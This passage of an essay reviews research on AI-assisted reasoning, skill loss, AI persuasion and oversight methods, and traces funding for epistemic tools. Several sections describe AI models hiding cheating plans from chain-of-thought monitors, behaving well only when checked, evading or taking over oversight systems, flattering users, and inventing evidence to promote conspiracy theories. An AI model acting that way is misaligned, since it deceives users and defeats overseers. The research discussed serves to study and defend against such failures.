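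Part of that gap may have come from how Liu and colleagues excluded participants. They dropped people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. The second experiment instead used a pretest taken without AI. Among its 585 participants, the gap shrank to 0.20 standard deviations, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In another experiment, on reading comprehension, people also did worse once the AI was gone.

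These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, so they measure how people perform just after losing help and can't show that anyone lost an ability. Participants also earned the same money however many problems they solved, so some may have been able to do the fractions but no longer felt like it. That loss of motivation could still matter if, for example, it made a legislator less willing to read a dull report on grid reserves.

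The best-known evidence on experienced professionals is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. It covered 19 endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, at four Polish centres that had started using AI to flag possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients in the three months before the AI was introduced. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 patients examined without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

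| Who was tested | Result without AI | Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils who had practised with ordinary ChatGPT | 17% lower test scores | Pupils who never had AI | Learning a new topic |
| Pupils who had practised with the hint-giving version | About the same test scores | Pupils who never had AI | Learning a new topic |
| Adults, first fractions experiment | 57% of problems solved, 20% skipped | 74% solved, 11% skipped | Performance minutes after losing help |
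| Adults, second fractions experiment | 71% solved, 10% skipped | 77% solved, 7% skipped | Performance minutes after losing help |
| Experienced endoscopists | Adenomas found in 22.4% of patients | 28.4% before AI arrived | An established skill over several months |

Of these results, the endoscopists' comes closest to showing the loss of a lasting ability. But the comparison between the periods before and after AI was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall. The doctors were also still using AI for other patients, so they may have been paying less attention when it was off, and might have recovered within weeks if it had been removed permanently.

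A study of only six doctors offers weak evidence in the other direction. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had trained with AI to those who had trained conventionally, and concluded that AI training improved endoscopists' later work.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) recommends testing people without help, after a delay and on tasks that differ from the ones they practised. None of the results in the table clearly meets all three conditions. Liu and colleagues do cite a 2025 study by Barcaui that found lasting losses among undergraduates after coursework with AI. They also cite a 2026 study by Shen and Tamkin, from Anthropic, on AI help and coding skill, but class it among studies limited by small samples.

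The experiment most relevant to the legislator may be one on general knowledge by Melumad and Yun. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes how they had people learn about a topic with either Google or an AI, then write advice to a friend without help. Those who used the AI spent less time learning and learned less, and readers found their advice less helpful. Cash and colleagues attribute this to the AI doing the searching and summarising, which sense-making tools are also supposed to take over.

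Cash and colleagues are less worried about basic abilities such as attention and working memory. Training hardly improves these abilities, so they suspect that a lack of practice won't do much harm either, though nobody knows what decades of AI use would do. If they are right, people who forgot how a grid works could still learn it again, but they would need books, teachers and motivation. Clarke lists the closure of schools as one possible obstacle.

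### Deference in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, a study led by Anthropic researchers, looks at what people hand over to AI in ordinary use, whereas experiments show what happens when researchers take the AI away. The study covers 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. AI classifiers rated each conversation for three risks: that the user would come to believe something false, hand over a moral judgement, or let the AI make a choice that depended on the user's own values.

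Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false belief, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, though that would be 76,000 a day at 100 million conversations a day. In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that the user had adopted a false belief and acted on it. The researchers think the true rate is higher, because people who regret following advice seldom return to the chat to say so. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about society and culture, and fewer than 1% of those about software.

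These low rates are less reassuring about premise 4 than they seem. The study counts someone as disempowered if their beliefs are false or if their judgements or actions don't fit their values. It deliberately excludes the loss of a capacity unless it has one of those effects. A legislator who followed correct advice on the gas stations, in line with her own priorities, would not appear in the figures even if she couldn't explain her vote. The study therefore provides some evidence about harmful deference today but very little about whether users understand more or less than they used to.

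In their paper on epistemic risks, Yang and colleagues connect such individual habits to society as a whole. They describe three mechanisms behind these risks. AI can persuade and manipulate people. It can take over so much of their thinking that they become worse at it. And people and AI systems can learn from each other's output in loops that narrow the range of ideas available to both. They think this narrowing is already making ideas more alike and may eventually fragment society.

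They also expect the mechanisms to strengthen one another. In the power-grid example, a legislature that has stopped reading technical reports would be easier to mislead about the gas stations. Its speeches would then become training data for the next advisory tool, which would repeat the mistake with an official source to support it.

Yang and colleagues present all this as a risk and don't predict it. They think AI could improve how people form beliefs more than anything before it, but that it won't do so by default. They want changes in the design of AI, in how people use it, and in institutions and incentives, before society loses the capacity to make them. The paper is best read as a reason for precaution. The evidence for its second mechanism includes short experiments like those above, and nobody has measured the several further steps between a worse score on three fractions and a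 society that can't govern itself.

### Designs that leave people some of the work

The Turkish trial is the best evidence that design matters, because it assigned the hint-giving version of ChatGPT at random. Pupils who used this version solved 127% more practice problems than pupils without AI, but did about as well on the test. The hints prevented the harm but didn't help pupils learn more.

The pattern also appears among the adults who did fractions. In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, close to the 77% in the group without AI. But participants chose how to use the AI, and those who ignored it solved 89%, more than the group that was never offered it, which suggests that more determined participants chose to work without it. Cash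 and colleagues mention early evidence that AI can also improve later unaided work by giving feedback or examples to imitate.

The timing of AI use seems to matter too. Time (2026) reports on research in which people with enough time for a task did worse if they used AI early on. They remembered less and tended to stick to the AI's first framing. Those who thought the problem through before using AI engaged more deeply with opposing views. A legislator with ten minutes before a vote doesn't have enough time to do that, so she would need the tool days earlier.

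A forecasting tool could apply this by asking her to estimate the chance of a winter shortage before it showed its own figure. It could then give its reasons, such as how often both countries have had freezing weather at the same time and how much power each could generate. The school trial doesn't show that reading the reasons would be enough for her to learn, since a full explanation may work more like a finished answer than a hint. The trial in which a GPT-4 assistant made people's forecasts more accurate doesn't show this either, because it measured forecasts people made while using the assistant. A better test would have legislators use forecasts with or without reasons for several months, then ask them to judge a new energy bill without the tool.

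Regular practice without AI is an obvious safeguard, but it may not be enough. Parliamentary staff could, for example, prepare every fourth briefing unaided. However, the Polish doctors kept examining some patients without AI, and their detection rate fell in those examinations. Cash and colleagues list refresher training, and how often people would need it, among the open questions.

*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) proposes several other safeguards for public debate. Tools could offer several options instead of one recommendation, leave AI help off until someone asks for it, require people to check what the AI has written, and add deliberate obstacles to keep people from reaching a conclusion too quickly. In the gas station vote, a tool could present the best case for voting each way and ask the legislator which assumption she doubts.

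Most users may not want such a tool. Most of the AI users in Liu and colleagues' study asked directly for answers, and in *Who's in Charge?*, conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment got more approval from users than the average conversation. A company that trains its models on approval, or competes for busy customers, will be tempted to supply conclusions. A parliament that buys one tool for all its members has more freedom to require the harder design in the contract. It could also pay for a yearly test of what members and their staff can still work out without the tool.

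## Whether the tools can be trusted

A yearly test could show whether members of parliament still understand the power grid without their advisory tool, but not whether the tool deserves their trust (premise 5).

Premise 5 has a circularity problem. The tools are meant for a world so dependent on AI that people can't follow it unaided, but those people can't easily check what an AI tool tells them about it. Suppose nobody at city hall can explain an AI-written budget, so a councillor asks an AI assistant whether it is sound. If the assistant was trained on users' ratings, it learned to give answers that seemed clear and convincing to people who couldn't judge whether they were true. In Christiano's failure stories, the same pressure to seem helpful eventually leads advisers to convince their clients that all is well.

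Part II of *What failure looks like* describes this problem for "immune systems", Christiano's term for attempts to suppress AI systems that seek influence. An immune system works only while it understands more than the systems it polices. If AI becomes more sophisticated than people, the immune system has to be automated, and training could then make it seek influence too. Systems that can outthink it can also avoid detection, and might take it over. A tool that warns citizens about AI-run institutions does a similar job, though Christiano doesn't discuss advisory software here.

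The councillor's assistant could mislead her through carelessness, because it makes mistakes or because its training rewarded pleasing answers. It could also be misaligned and mislead her in pursuit of an aim she doesn't share. A misaligned assistant may behave well whenever it expects someone to check, so a safeguard that catches carelessness can easily miss deliberate deception.

### Whether truth has an advantage

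Circularity would matter less if true claims were more convincing than false ones. A study in *Science* by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) seemed encouraging. People who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to the specific evidence each person found persuasive. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

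In 2026 *Science* issued an expression of concern about the study. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the authors applied their criteria for screening participants inconsistently. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that they maintain the findings stand. Their corrected data, released in September 2026, cover 2,044 people instead of the original 2,190 and still show a fall of about 20%.

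Old conspiracy theories are easy to argue against because decades of rebuttals exist. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested conversations with an AI on new theories that followed the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. The study randomly assigned 1,514 believers to a conversation with the AI, a sheet of 15 sourced facts, or a chat about cats and dogs, according to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*. The AI reduced belief even though investigators knew little at the time, and it told people when there was too little information to draw a conclusion.

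In all these experiments, the AI argued against the conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues also tested an AI that argued for them. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. Nearly all the theories were false. They then randomly assigned each participant to an AI that argued for or against the theory, and participants rated their belief again.

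| AI model | Fall in belief when AI argued against | Rise in belief when AI argued for |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 12.1 | 13.6 |
| GPT-4o with its usual safeguards | 12.9 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | 11.0 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.1 | 23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3 | 16.1 |
| Grok 4 | 18.5 | 20.9 |

Without an instruction to be truthful, the AI was about as good at spreading false beliefs as at correcting them. The instruction reduced the rise in false belief by about two-thirds and barely affected how well the AI corrected false beliefs. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the AI began to present accurate information and ended up arguing against the false belief.

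OpenAI's GPT-5.2 behaved this way without being told to. Like the other three companies' models, it had permission to invent evidence, but it argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote it. Across all of those conversations, belief in the theory fell by 14 points, and 3.6% of the model's claims were false, compared with 41% for Claude, 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini.

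An AI can also mislead people without lying. Even when instructed to be truthful, GPT-4o raised belief somewhat by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues call this paltering. A tool that only checks sentences one at a time would miss it.

Truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. People also became much less willing to post in favour of a theory after the AI argued against it, while arguments for a theory had little effect on what they would post. When a second AI conversation corrected the false claims immediately afterwards, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. In the councillor's case, though, someone would have to know that the assistant had misled her before they could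 correct the false claims.

### Many claims, fewer of them true

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with an AI instructed to change their mind. The researchers used 19 models and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Giving many facts was more persuasive than storytelling or appealing to moral values, and each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift in opinion of about 0.3 points on a 100-point scale.

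The most persuasive methods also made the AI less accurate. When researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

One experiment closely matches Christiano's contrast between persuading someone and helping them find out what is true. The researchers trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move the listener. An AI then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With open-source models, this made the AI 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, although the researchers had not rewarded inaccuracy. The false claims seem to have been a by-product, since telling a model to make up information led to more false claims but did not make the model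 significantly more persuasive.

AI is now more persuasive than human experts in written conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of people on British policy questions. The table shows how far each group moved participants' opinions on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

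| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a £1,000 prize. Practising against the AI that had beaten them didn't significantly improve their results. They tied with the AI only when the researchers limited it to human speed and length. Without those limits, it sent almost 300 words within a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. The AI also raised more money for charity. Listeners who could donate part of a £1 bonus gave about 21p more than the comparison group after talking to an AI, and 7p more after talking to a professional fundraiser.

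For premise 5, the most worrying result is that listeners couldn't detect inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners thought their partner had lied. People also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. The effects faded, with the AI's falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but a councillor who consults an assistant every week would keep renewing them.

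Most chatbot users haven't encountered one instructed to mislead them, and the results are better in ordinary use. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and the monitoring company NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on recent false stories from China, Iran and Russia. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery. Russia had shelled it, and every chatbot rejected the premise. On average, chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. They did better than ordinary search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse.

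In a private conversation, truth has no reliable advantage over falsehood. It gains an advantage when people think about what they would say in public, and a much larger one when developers design the model to favour truth. Whether an assistant spreads true or false beliefs depends mainly on the people who train and instruct it, because its users can't tell them apart.

### Flattery and political slant

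Even developers who don't intend to mislead anyone can train a model to flatter. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively agreeable, and said it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback.

Users may reward an assistant for agreeing with them. In the first experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, people found the AI more collaborative when it argued for a theory they half believed than when it argued against it. They also rated its arguments as stronger (4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8), and their trust in AI rose more. One comparison that pools all four experiments found the opposite, so the preference may not be general. But the preference is consistent with the finding that Claude's users gave higher than average approval to conversations with a risk of disempowerment.

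Political slant is harder to measure, because people disagree about what a neutral answer would be. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, 2025), more than 10,000 Americans judged AI answers to political questions, and both Republicans and Democrats often perceived a left-leaning slant. These perceptions don't show that the answers were wrong, but a tool that half the public considers partisan can't easily settle disputes between the parties.

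The fact-checker in the 2024 conspiracy study found no liberal or conservative bias in the AI's claims. An assistant can still slant an answer by choosing which true claims to include, for example by telling the councillor about every saving in the budget and none of the debts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that an AI company could tilt public debate by deciding which positions its models will argue for, even if everyone had equal access to the models.

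### Checking the steps

One proposal is to judge an AI by how it reaches a conclusion. Ought, a non-profit machine learning lab, argued for this approach in April 2022, calling it process supervision. A developer breaks a task into steps that people can understand, then trains and checks the AI on each step. Under outcome supervision, the developer instead adjusts the whole system until its final results score well.

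Ought's example is someone deciding whether to take iron supplements. An assistant would:

1. Make the question precise, including the kind of iron, the benefit the person hopes for and what would settle the decision.
2. Search for relevant papers.
3. Ask of each paper whether it studied this question in similar people, whether it is a randomised trial or a combined analysis of trials, and whether its risk of bias is acceptable.
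4. Discard every paper that fails any of these tests.
5. Combine the remaining studies into an answer that explains the evidence.
6. If none remain, relax the question and search again.

Someone who doubts the assistant's answer can check the list of discarded papers for good trials that it wrongly excluded. An assistant trained only on user satisfaction might give the same answer, but nobody could tell whether it based that answer on the trials or on what users like to hear.

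Ought claimed two benefits for process supervision. First, it works where nobody can measure the result in time, as with policy decisions or forecasts decades ahead. Without such a method, AI will improve faster at persuasion than at long-range judgement, because developers can easily collect data on whether a short conversation persuaded someone. Second, if developers don't reward the final result, the AI has no measured result to game.

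This was the original rationale for Elicit, Ought's AI research assistant. Ought started with scientific literature reviews because researchers already care about how someone reached a conclusion. About 1,500 people used Elicit each month at the time, and Ought hoped to extend it to any task involving evidence, plans and decisions. When a reader worried that careless people would use it for harmful projects, Ought replied that Elicit would help them reason better and notice more of the unintended consequences. The reader remained uneasy, arguing that important actors rarely care enough even about risks they can foresee, such as pandemics.

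The main objection to process supervision is that outcome supervision usually performs better, and Ought largely conceded this. A developer can almost always improve a system on any single measure by training all its parts together. The parts then lose their separate meanings, so nobody can check them individually. Computer vision and language processing had both moved to this kind of training. Ought hoped that most systems would still be largely process-based by the time AI transformed society.

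Since 2025, training has mostly moved towards rewarding final answers instead of individual steps. That January, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its R1 model mainly by rewarding correct answers in mathematics and coding. It had also tried rewarding steps, but found it hard to define a step or judge whether one was correct. Such models write out their reasoning, which looks like the record Ought wanted. But OpenAI researchers reported in March 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing down plans to cheat on coding tasks, it learned to cheat without writing the plans down. Readable steps are therefore useful evidence only if training hasn't taught the model to make them look good.

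### When the assistant knows it will be checked

In process-based supervision, an AI prints out each proposed step for people to judge. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* objects that this relies on the hope that the printout describes everything important the AI is doing. An AI could spend hours working out a scheme of its own and then print an innocent-looking first step.

The post examines a version of process supervision proposed by Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, in which people score each proposed step before anyone carries it out, and developers never train the AI on what happens afterwards. The AI therefore gets no reward for gaining money or influence in the real world. According to the post, this solves part of the problem, but the AI's explanations will probably become gradually more elaborate, until they turn into manipulation and even disinformation on points the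 auditors can't check. An AI could also acquire long-term aims of its own during training, and scoring the steps wouldn't remove them.

According to the post, the approach is also likely to reduce performance greatly. An AI trained this way chooses each step only by how it will look to the auditors, so it won't take a step whose value depends on months of earlier work unless the auditors review that work too. Researchers now also call the approach MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In 2025, a team at Google DeepMind reported that it prevented some multi-step cheating, but only in small test environments.

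Spot checks are less likely to catch deception than carelessness. Suppose an assistant makes 200 decisions about which papers to include, and a person checks 20 of them at random. If the assistant is careless and gets 10 wrong, the person has about a two-thirds chance of finding at least one mistake. If it is misaligned and changes only the one decision that determines the answer, the chance of catching it is 10%, or lower if the assistant can predict which decisions the person will check.

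Research on scalable oversight tries to help people catch errors in AI output by giving them AI assistance. In one method, called debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers before a human judge. A councillor reviewing a budget would hear one system argue that it is sound and the other argue that it hides a deficit, pointing to a table where the pension costs disappear. She could then check that table without understanding the rest of the budget. The method depends on lies being easier to expose than to defend.

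*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested debate on questions about a story that the judges hadn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. Judges also became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. The researchers made debaters more persuasive without further training, for instance by generating several arguments and using the one that a judge model rated most convincing. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues selected replies in a similar way for an AI with no opponent, its claims became less accurate. But the judges in the debates could rely on software that confirmed quotations from the story were genuine. Judges of a debate about a city budget would have no such authoritative text if AI systems also kept the accounts. Debate can work against a misaligned assistant if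 its opponent is willing and able to expose it. It fails if both debaters have the same aim, or if the true objection is too complicated to demonstrate, as with the sceptical auditors in Christiano's 2021 story.

### Outside tests and rival tools

Buyers could at least use independent tests to find out which assistants often make false claims. The gap between 3.6% and 89% false claims in the conspiracy experiment is large enough to matter to anyone choosing a model. Such tests are only partly circular, because people can check a sample by hand. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used an AI to rate hundreds of thousands of claims, then compared a subset of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers and found a correlation of 0.84.

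Tests are less useful for questions whose answers nobody knows, which include most of the questions in the failure stories. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber supports AI advisers but worries that it may be too hard to confirm that their advice is wise. He also expects "truth-washing", in which many groups claim that their AI is truthful and buyers can't tell which claims are true. A misaligned assistant can also pass a test by recognising it and behaving well while it lasts.

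The councillor could also ask several assistants from competing companies. If each of three assistants misses 25% of false claims and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only about 1.6%. But suppose every assistant misses the same 10% of false claims, perhaps because they all learned from the same official documents. If each still misses 25% overall, all three will miss about 10%, and adding more assistants can't bring that below 10%.

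Rival tools offer some protection against deliberate deception, because a company has little reason to hide a competitor's lies. If the same person had consulted all four models in the conspiracy experiment, GPT-5.2's advice would usually have contradicted the others'. The disagreement would have shown the person that something was wrong, but not which model to believe. The protection disappears if the companies are all tempted to deceive people in the same way, for example by playing down the dangers of AI, or if their assistants have all acquired similar aims in training.

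### Whether alignment has to come first

These safeguards all work better against carelessness than against deception, and they weaken as AI moves further beyond what people can check. So a tool that interprets a world nobody understands would be trustworthy only if researchers had already solved much of the alignment problem. Ought expected the problem of making such tools trustworthy to merge with the alignment problem for this reason. If developers only know how to train AI on measurable results, either people can't use it for most of what they care about, or they have powerful systems pursuing flawed goals.

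People can use tools whose work they can still check before alignment is solved. An AI forecaster builds up a track record on questions that resolve within months. A program that traces a figure to its source lets the reader check it against the original document. An assistant that helps people find errors in other AI systems' work could even help solve alignment. These uses need AI that is accurate enough and leaves evidence people can inspect, and they are most valuable before AI systems can consistently deceive whoever checks them.

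An assistant that is aligned in Christiano's narrow sense, meaning that it tries to do what its operator wants, might still not deserve its users' trust. In the conspiracy experiment, the operators were researchers who wanted the models to promote false beliefs, and Claude, Gemini and Grok mostly obeyed. By that definition they behaved as aligned systems, and GPT-5.2 did not, because it served the person it was talking to instead of its operators. The councillor needs an assistant that would stay honest with her even if its maker, or the mayor who pays for it, wanted her to approve the budget.

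## How the idea reached funders and research agendas

The earliest grants for epistemic tools as AI safety work went to Ought and paid for research on how people could trust AI reasoning they couldn't check. Later funders had other aims, such as better forecasts, fewer mistakes by governments or freer debate. The Future of Life Foundation named gradual catastrophe as a reason to fund the tools, but the largest programme, at Coefficient Giving, did not.

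### Ought and the Future Fund

In 2018 Open Philanthropy, a large US charitable funder, gave Ought $525,000. Open Philanthropy expected Ought to study deliberation and amplification, which it considered relevant to AI alignment. In amplification, a person answers a hard question with help from many copies of an AI, each handling a small part. Further grants of $1 million in 2019 and about $1.6 million in 2020 brought the total to about $3.1 million.

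Christiano, who was then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, also gave Ought some of his own money in 2018. He published *What failure looks like* in March 2019, after Open Philanthropy's first grant to Ought, so the post can't have prompted that grant. He may already have held the views in the post, but Open Philanthropy said its reason for the grant was that the research could help people supervise AI.

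The Future Fund began in February 2022, with the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried as its main donor. It listed "epistemic institutions" among the areas it wanted to support, alongside AI and biological risks. Its project ideas in this area included new prediction markets, polls of experts on every important subject, and journalism with higher standards of evidence. These ideas relied mostly on people rather than AI. The fund's clearest investment in an AI tool was a $5 million grant to Ought for Elicit, which it justified as research on supervising AI through its reasoning. The fund ended in November 2022, when Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, went bankrupt.

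Elicit became a separate company in 2023 and raised $9 million from investors, then another $22 million in 2025. The total is nearly four times what Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund had granted. Elicit is therefore a good example of Qureshi's point that a charitable project can attract private investment. But its investors were backing a product for people who search scientific literature as part of their jobs, which is little evidence of whether anyone would invest in a tool that helps residents follow an AI-written city budget.

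### Open Philanthropy's forecasting programme

Open Philanthropy funded forecasting for years before it started a dedicated forecasting programme in early 2024. Its earlier grants went to platforms such as Metaculus and INFER, which collects forecasts for policymakers. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and the programme became the Forecasting Fund.

The fund argued that officials in fields such as national security and public health often rely on intuition or vague language. As Coefficient Giving explains, "probably" could mean 60% to one person and 90% to another. With explicit probabilities, people can measure accuracy and learn whose predictions to trust. The fund was particularly interested in AI and biotechnology because errors of judgement there could be disastrous. This reasoning is close to Finnveden's argument about avoidable mistakes, and it would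 apply as much to a sudden danger as to a gradual one.

When Open Philanthropy announced the programme, one experienced forecaster replied that most of its earlier forecasting grants seemed much less valuable than its AI safety grants. His own top funding priority was AI products for forecasting and reasoning, such as Elicit and FutureSearch. He also worried that accurate AI wouldn't persuade people of the truth, since their beliefs often depend on status and social circles. Within two years the programme was asking for such products. By then others had made similar suggestions and AI forecasters had improved greatly, so the change can't be credited to his advice.

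### A contest and a hackathon

In 2024 AI Impacts ran an essay contest on automating wisdom and philosophy. The organisers reasoned that people choose more wisely when they understand the issues and have good advice. They expected AI to create unfamiliar situations, and people's choices to depend increasingly on how well AI could think about them. According to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts awards $25k for essays on automating wisdom and philosophy*, an automatically written summary, the prizes totalled $25,000. The largest, $7,000, went to Rudolf Laine for work on wisdom and AI.

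The judges' comments in AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* suggest that the subject was still at an early stage. One judge praised an entry's account of what wisdom is and its model of how wisdom might grow, but found its practical section on what language models could contribute clearly weaker.

The 2026 *AI Philosophy Competition* tests how well AI can do philosophy. Entrants submit essays written mostly by AI and explain how they produced them. A committee of philosophers, including David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, judges the entries. The competition offers $11,000 in prizes, including $5,000 for creative methods, and is open until 31 October 2026.

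By early 2025 the work had a name, "AI for Epistemics". Elicit and Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, held a one-day hackathon where about 40 people spent eight hours building prototypes. Manifund's *AI for Epistemics Hackathon* reports that the judges assessed nine projects and divided $10,000 among three winners:

- A program that looks for errors serious enough to justify retracting a scientific paper. Its builders tried it on 100 papers.
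- A tool that finds where readers' comments dispute an article and highlights the disputed passages.
- A decision aid in which AI suggests options and the factors that matter, then a simple formula calculates each option's score.

Andreas Stuhlmüller, who founded Ought and now runs Elicit, explained the purpose in his opening speech. He expected companies and governments to adopt AI in such a rush that they would make mistakes because they had no time to think. He also expected people who worked without AI to become uncompetitive. People would use AI to make decisions either way, so he thought better tools could make a large difference. He thought builders most needed to work out how to tell whether a tool improves someone's thinking or is just fun to use.

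In both Stuhlmüller's reasoning and the gradual failure stories, competition pushes people to rely on AI. But Stuhlmüller was worried about bad decisions, and he didn't describe a permanent loss of control.

The event's organisers said they had hoped for 15 to 20 projects and more people from outside their own circle, but two of the three prizes went to teams from Elicit. They also saw no clear way for the prototypes to reach users. Austin Chen of Manifund called the field tiny and said that most of the people who cared about it might be in the room.

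### A fellowship for founders

The Future of Life Foundation (FLF), a charity that helps people start new organisations, ran the first substantial training programme on the subject. Its 2025 fellowship lasted 12 weeks, from 14 July to 3 October. Each fellow received a stipend of $25,000 to $50,000, a desk in the San Francisco Bay Area and advice from experts. The job posting, *AI for Human Reasoning Fellowship*, invited applications from professionals, entrepreneurs and people early in their careers from any country.

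FLF's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, the longer announcement, links funding most directly to the danger of a slow catastrophe. In it, FLF warns that confused leaders could steer the world into "gradual or acute catastrophe". It hopes that good tools will lead away from a future in which people are increasingly irrelevant, the outcome Kulveit and colleagues fear. But FLF also argues that being well informed matters whether AI takes off gradually or suddenly, so an applicant who rejected premise 1 could still have accepted its case.

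FLF wanted the fellows to finish with prototypes and plans, present them to possible funders and in some cases found new organisations. A reply to a reader's question on Forethought's newsletter, apparently from someone at the foundation, says that several projects from the 2025 group have continued, some with FLF's support, and that the foundation was considering more fellowships but hadn't decided. Continued work is a better sign than a one-day demonstration, but it doesn't show that anyone outside the field uses the tools.

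### Grants for free inquiry

The Cosmos Institute, which supports work on philosophy and AI, funds similar tools for a different reason. It and its partner, the American free speech organisation Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), want AI to preserve open inquiry and independent thought. Neither goal depends on a theory of how AI might cause a catastrophe.

The Cosmos Institute's *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* introduces the second group of recipients, 24 builders chosen from hundreds of applications. Some work on related subjects such as human autonomy. Each grant is worth $1,000 to $10,000, so the grants total at most $240,000. Recipients have 90 days to produce a prototype.

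Some of the projects closely resemble tools that AI safety researchers have proposed. Hydrangea labels social media posts whose claims differ from their sources. DeliberationBench compares how much people are persuaded by AI and by discussion among a varied group of people. Another project is an attempt to build an assistant that is enjoyable to use but doesn't flatter its users. A separate grant supports research on preventing AI from concentrating power. Of the recipients' work, this research is the most closely connected to gradual disempowerment.

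Cosmos and FIRE came to these projects out of concern for free thought, so someone could accept the case for the tools without accepting the safety argument. For the same reason, a growing number of epistemic tools isn't evidence that the safety argument is spreading.

### Forethought's call to builders

Forethought offered builders ideas rather than money in *Design sketches for a more sensible world*, an overview published on 5 February 2026. It describes 19 possible technologies and is explicitly intended to encourage people to build things inspired by them. The overview compares humanity's development of AI to opening the airlock on an unknown planet to see whether there is air, which people might survive, but only by luck.

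Only eight of the 19 technologies are in the categories for collective epistemics and strategic awareness, which include claim checking and forecasting. Three others help groups coordinate, and five are personal assistants that help people make decisions they won't regret, for example by preparing a briefing before a meeting or warning someone who is about to send an angry message.

The remaining three let people share or check information without exposing secrets. One is a trusted system that could inspect confidential records and report only whether someone had kept an agreement. In the two-firm example, each firm could let the system inspect its payroll without showing it to the other firm.

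The overview's main reason for building these tools is to prevent avoidable mistakes, although Forethought's separate sketches of strategic awareness tools mention gradual disempowerment. The overview also says the problems might be too hard even for a well-informed society.

### Coefficient Giving's call for proposals

The largest planned investment came from the Forecasting Fund. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* invited work on AI for forecasting and on AI for sound reasoning. Coefficient Giving planned to grant about $8–10 million and expected a typical project to receive $100,000 to $1 million over six months to two years. At an average of $500,000, this would fund 16 to 20 projects.

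In the forecasting half, Coefficient Giving asked for other tools as well as accurate bots. One would break a vague question, such as what effect an AI tax would have, into measurable questions about employment, prices and government revenue. Another would build a mathematical model of the causes behind a forecast, so that an official could see which assumption mattered most. Coefficient Giving also wanted written explanations suited to different decision-makers, because a good forecasting record alone often fails to convince them.

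Under sound reasoning, Coefficient Giving wanted tools such as fact-checkers, programs that trace a claim to its origin, and "arbitrators" that help people on opposite sides understand each other. One kind of arbitrator would read a debate and propose bets that the participants could make about their disagreement. The call also set out a research agenda for testing AI models:

| Quality | How a researcher might test it |
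|---|---|
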